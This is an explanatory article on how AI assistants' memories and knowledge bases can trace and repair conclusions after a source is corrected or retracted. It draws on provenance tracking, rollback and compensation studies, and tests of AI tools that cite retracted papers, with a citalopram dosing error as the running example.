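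Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a system that stores each combination of assumptions sufficient to support a belief. The claim about unsteadiness has two, {Study A} and {Study B}. The claim about hospital stays has only {Study A}, and the claim about money only {Study A, price list}. If Study A is withdrawn, the system crosses out every combination that contains it, leaving only {Study B}. An owner could also use these lists before anything goes wrong to find conclusions that rest on a single study. However, the number of combinations can grow very quickly as beliefs build on one another.

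### How many links are enough

Both of these older programs work from explicit justifications, which a language model doesn't normally supply when it writes a page from a dozen sources. Chae and colleagues therefore asked a model to list the stored entries that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the links it listed led to only about half of the conclusions that had depended on a corrected fact. Yet repairs that followed those links reached 95% to 100% of the conclusions that were actually wrong, compared with about two thirds when the same number of links were chosen at random.

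The model could leave out so many links because only about a quarter of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact were wrong afterwards. The links it did record nearly always included enough support to settle the conclusion. In the sleeping pill example, a link to Study B is enough to keep the warning about unsteadiness, so a missing link to Study A does no harm. If Study B were later discredited too, the system would have to check all the original sources again, including those it hadn't linked.

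The simulation used simple logical rules, under which several facts could often support the same answer. A total, however, changes when any of its numbers changes. On the public lookup test, 94% to 100% of the stored findings downstream of an update changed, so few of the links were unnecessary.

Recording links during writing also takes much less computing than working them out later. In the simulation, one model used about 100,000 tokens per run to identify the supporting entries but saved only about 2,100 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. An ordinary program that recorded links by a fixed rule added 1.8 milliseconds and 384 bytes.

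### Removing the copies

Once the system has a list of affected pages, it must decide whether to keep using them during the repair. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that first takes them all out of use, then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and puts back only the pages that pass a set of tests. If a page depends on another, the page it depends on must be ready first. A doctor who looked up citalopram during the repair would find a notice that the page was under repair, which is inconvenient but much safer than showing the wrong dose.

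Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems that don't trace derived copies. After a source had changed or gone, those systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available for use. MemoRepair left none, because it is designed to withdraw everything it can trace. The share of items it restored is more informative. After corrections in a test of software tools, it restored 45.1% of the items it had considered repairable and left the rest out of use. Attempting every possible repair would have restored 48.8% but used about 75% more resources.

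The method also depends on having nearly every provenance link. The researchers deleted a small share of the links at random and counted the affected items that stayed in use.

| Links missing | Affected items still in use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

These figures are close to what one would expect if the system could reach each item only through an unbroken chain of about 19 links. If 1% of links are missing, the chance that such a chain has a gap is 1 − 0.99¹⁹, or 17%. A wiki whose pages often draw on other pages could therefore need almost perfect records. Writing each page directly from its sources would keep the chains short and also reduce copying errors.

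A format check alone let through 88.6% of the faulty rebuilt items, and running sample tasks alone let through 29.8%. The combined checks caught all the faulty items.

### When the system has already acted

An agent may have used a bad entry to plan a task, call other software and save new notes before anyone notices. The method from Wang and colleagues follows recorded links from the bad entry through all these steps. It removes the entry, sets aside unsupported notes and reruns only the steps that the final answer needs.

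In 150 test cases from shopping, travel and customer support, the targeted method gave a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. The targeted method also kept all the sound memories and made 41.8% fewer calls to language models. But when the researchers used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Rerunning only what the current answer needs can leave problems that affect later questions. The tests also began with the faulty memories already identified, and finding them may be the hardest part in practice.

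Rerunning a task can also reproduce the original mistake. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a one-off slip from an error whose cause is still there, such as a misleading document that the agent will read again. When the cause is still there, the agent needs a note about what went wrong. If the medicines assistant misread the FDA's table of heart measurements, restoring the old page and fetching the notice again may well produce the same false limit.

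El Hamraoui and colleagues' recovery system also works backwards through an agent's steps to see whether the agent changed anything outside itself. If the agent only read information, the system can return it to an earlier point. If the agent sent a message, moved money or edited a database, the system checks the software's documentation to find out which changes are reversible and passes the case to a person. The researchers plan to have the system reverse some of these changes itself, but the current version doesn't.

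Where nobody can reverse an action, the remaining option is compensation, a further action that limits or offsets the harm. For the false citalopram limit, it might look like this:

| What has happened | What somebody can still do |
|---|---|
| The assistant filled in a prescription that nobody has signed | Delete it |
| A doctor sent the prescription, but the patient hasn't collected the drug | Cancel it with the pharmacy |
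| A doctor read the wrong answer | Send a correction that names the question and the right limit |
| A patient took too high a dose | Contact the patient and have a doctor decide what care is needed |

Database designers have long used a method called a saga, in which each step of a task has a prepared action to offset it. Ding and colleagues found a few attempts to adapt this method for AI agents. The method works only if someone has thought of the offsetting action beforehand, and some harm cannot be offset.

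### Repeated actions after a restore

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause harm. If an agent sends a prescription at 10:05 and somebody then restores its 10:00 state, the agent has no record of the prescription and may send another. In the *ACRFence* (2026) experiments, all ten restores led to a duplicate action, while ten runs without a restore produced none.

The standard protection is to give each request a unique number, so that the pharmacy's software can recognise a repeat and ignore it. But an agent that rewrites a request may give it a new number, which makes the repeat look like a separate prescription. An ordinary program should therefore assign the number and store it, with the log of completed actions, somewhere that a restore doesn't touch. The agent would check that log before acting again.

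Even this requires every outside service to cooperate. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties an agent's saved states to the actions it takes in other systems. A payment service can complete a payment just before the agent crashes, leaving the agent with no record of the result.

### Retracted papers as a practical test

Retracted scientific papers show how well AI tools handle publicly withdrawn sources. The journal publishes a notice, and the Retraction Watch database lists the retraction. Crossref, which keeps records of scholarly publications, distributes that database. Catalogues such as OpenAlex also flag retracted papers. An AI tool has to check its knowledge base against these lists, and again whenever they change.

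Lists of retracted papers seem fairly complete. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. But copies of retracted papers circulate without the notices. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. In a checked sample of these, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did nearly all the reading for the study, and Gracia co-founded a company that makes knowledge tools, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

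AI research tools have varied widely in how often they cite retracted papers. In June 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several of them questions based on 21 retracted papers. Ai2 ScholarQA cited 17 of the papers, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, according to beSpacific. Elicit said it removes papers flagged by OpenAlex, while Ai2 said its tool had no automatic check. Consensus, another of the tools, began combining retraction notices from publishers, other databases and Retraction Watch. It cited only five of the papers when the magazine tested it again in August.

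General chatbots did badly in tests from the same period. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek's figure may be low only because it seldom found the paper. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes another test, in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 reports on 217 papers that were retracted or under serious criticism. None of the reports mentioned the retraction or criticism.

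If a retraction notice is missing, a model can't be relied on to remember the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, showed three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. The models classified between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. Newer tools that search the web may do better if they look for a notice.

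Models use correction notices if they get them. Gracia showed five models pairs of passages from EU laws, one with an error and one with the official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When each passage had a date and was labeled as the original or the correction, the four larger models were right 99% to 100% of the time.

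A system can miss a retraction notice even if it checks every paper it downloads, because users also upload PDFs, as Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. A copy saved before the retraction contains no warning, so the system has to identify the paper and check whether it has been retracted.

A retraction removes a paper's support for a claim without proving the claim false. Of the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the training collection, 27% were retracted for errors or unreliable results, 11% for plagiarism and 10% for duplicate publication, according to their notices. Results that were published twice may still be sound. After a retraction, the system should check whether each conclusion has other support, as in the sleeping pill example, rather than store the opposite conclusion.

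*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well AI research systems avoid retracted work:

*R* = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95 whether that paper supports a minor detail or the main conclusion. The score therefore can't replace a record of what each conclusion depends on.

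### Why the time to detection matters most

A fast rollback helps little if the error has been in use for months. If doctors use an entry *u* times a day, and it takes *D* days to find an error and *R* days to reverse it, the number of uses is

*u*(*D* + *R*)

Suppose doctors use the citalopram entry 20 times a day, and the hospital takes 30 days to find the false limit and one day to remove it. The limit then affects 620 answers. Removing it in an hour instead of a day would reduce that number by about 19, while finding it in 15 days instead of 30 would reduce it by 300.

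This leaves out the copies. If the system writes one new page from the entry every ten days, and doctors use each such page five times a day, the copies add about *T*²/4 uses over *T* days. An error that lasts 30 days then affects about 825 answers, and one that lasts 60 days affects about 2,100, roughly two and a half times as many. In the simulation by Chae and colleagues, more wrong conclusions likewise built up when a fact was corrected later, so correcting the fact alone fell further short of a full repair.

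The owner can find widely used errors sooner by auditing answers as well as entries. Someone who checks 30 random entries a day in a knowledge base of 100,000 will take an average of about nine years to reach a particular one. If the assistant gives 2,000 answers a day and 20 of them use the citalopram entry, someone who checks 30 random answers a day will reach one of those 20 in just over three days on average. The auditor has to compare the answer with the FDA's label, not with the stored entry. Errors in rarely used entries could still last for years, but fewer people would rely on them.

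### Full history and deletion requests

Errors are easiest to investigate if the system never deletes anything. But a patient may ask the hospital to erase personal information, and EU data protection law gives people that right in many cases. There are exceptions, such as records that another law requires the hospital to keep.

A ledger that nobody can alter therefore helps with audits but makes deletion harder, and Ding and colleagues found that researchers had not reconciled the two. Provenance links help locate the copies that need deleting, but a summary that mixes many sources may have lost those links. Some systems only make old memories less likely to appear in a search, which leaves the information in the store. Commercial products can also require deletion in several places. In ChatGPT, for example, saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps need separate deletions,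 according to the survey.

One compromise is to keep personal details out of the permanent ledger, in a separate store that allows real deletion. The ledger would record that entry 4,812 existed, when the system used it and when someone deleted it. This preserves the sequence of events but not the full explanation. If the deleted detail was the patient's age, a later investigator might not be able to tell whether 20 mg or 40 mg was the right limit.

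If the hospital deletes a patient's information on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Thursday, the information comes back. To prevent this, the system has to keep its list of deletions outside the backup and reapply it after every restore. The list should contain only entry numbers, because a list of the deleted facts would preserve what the patient asked the hospital to erase.
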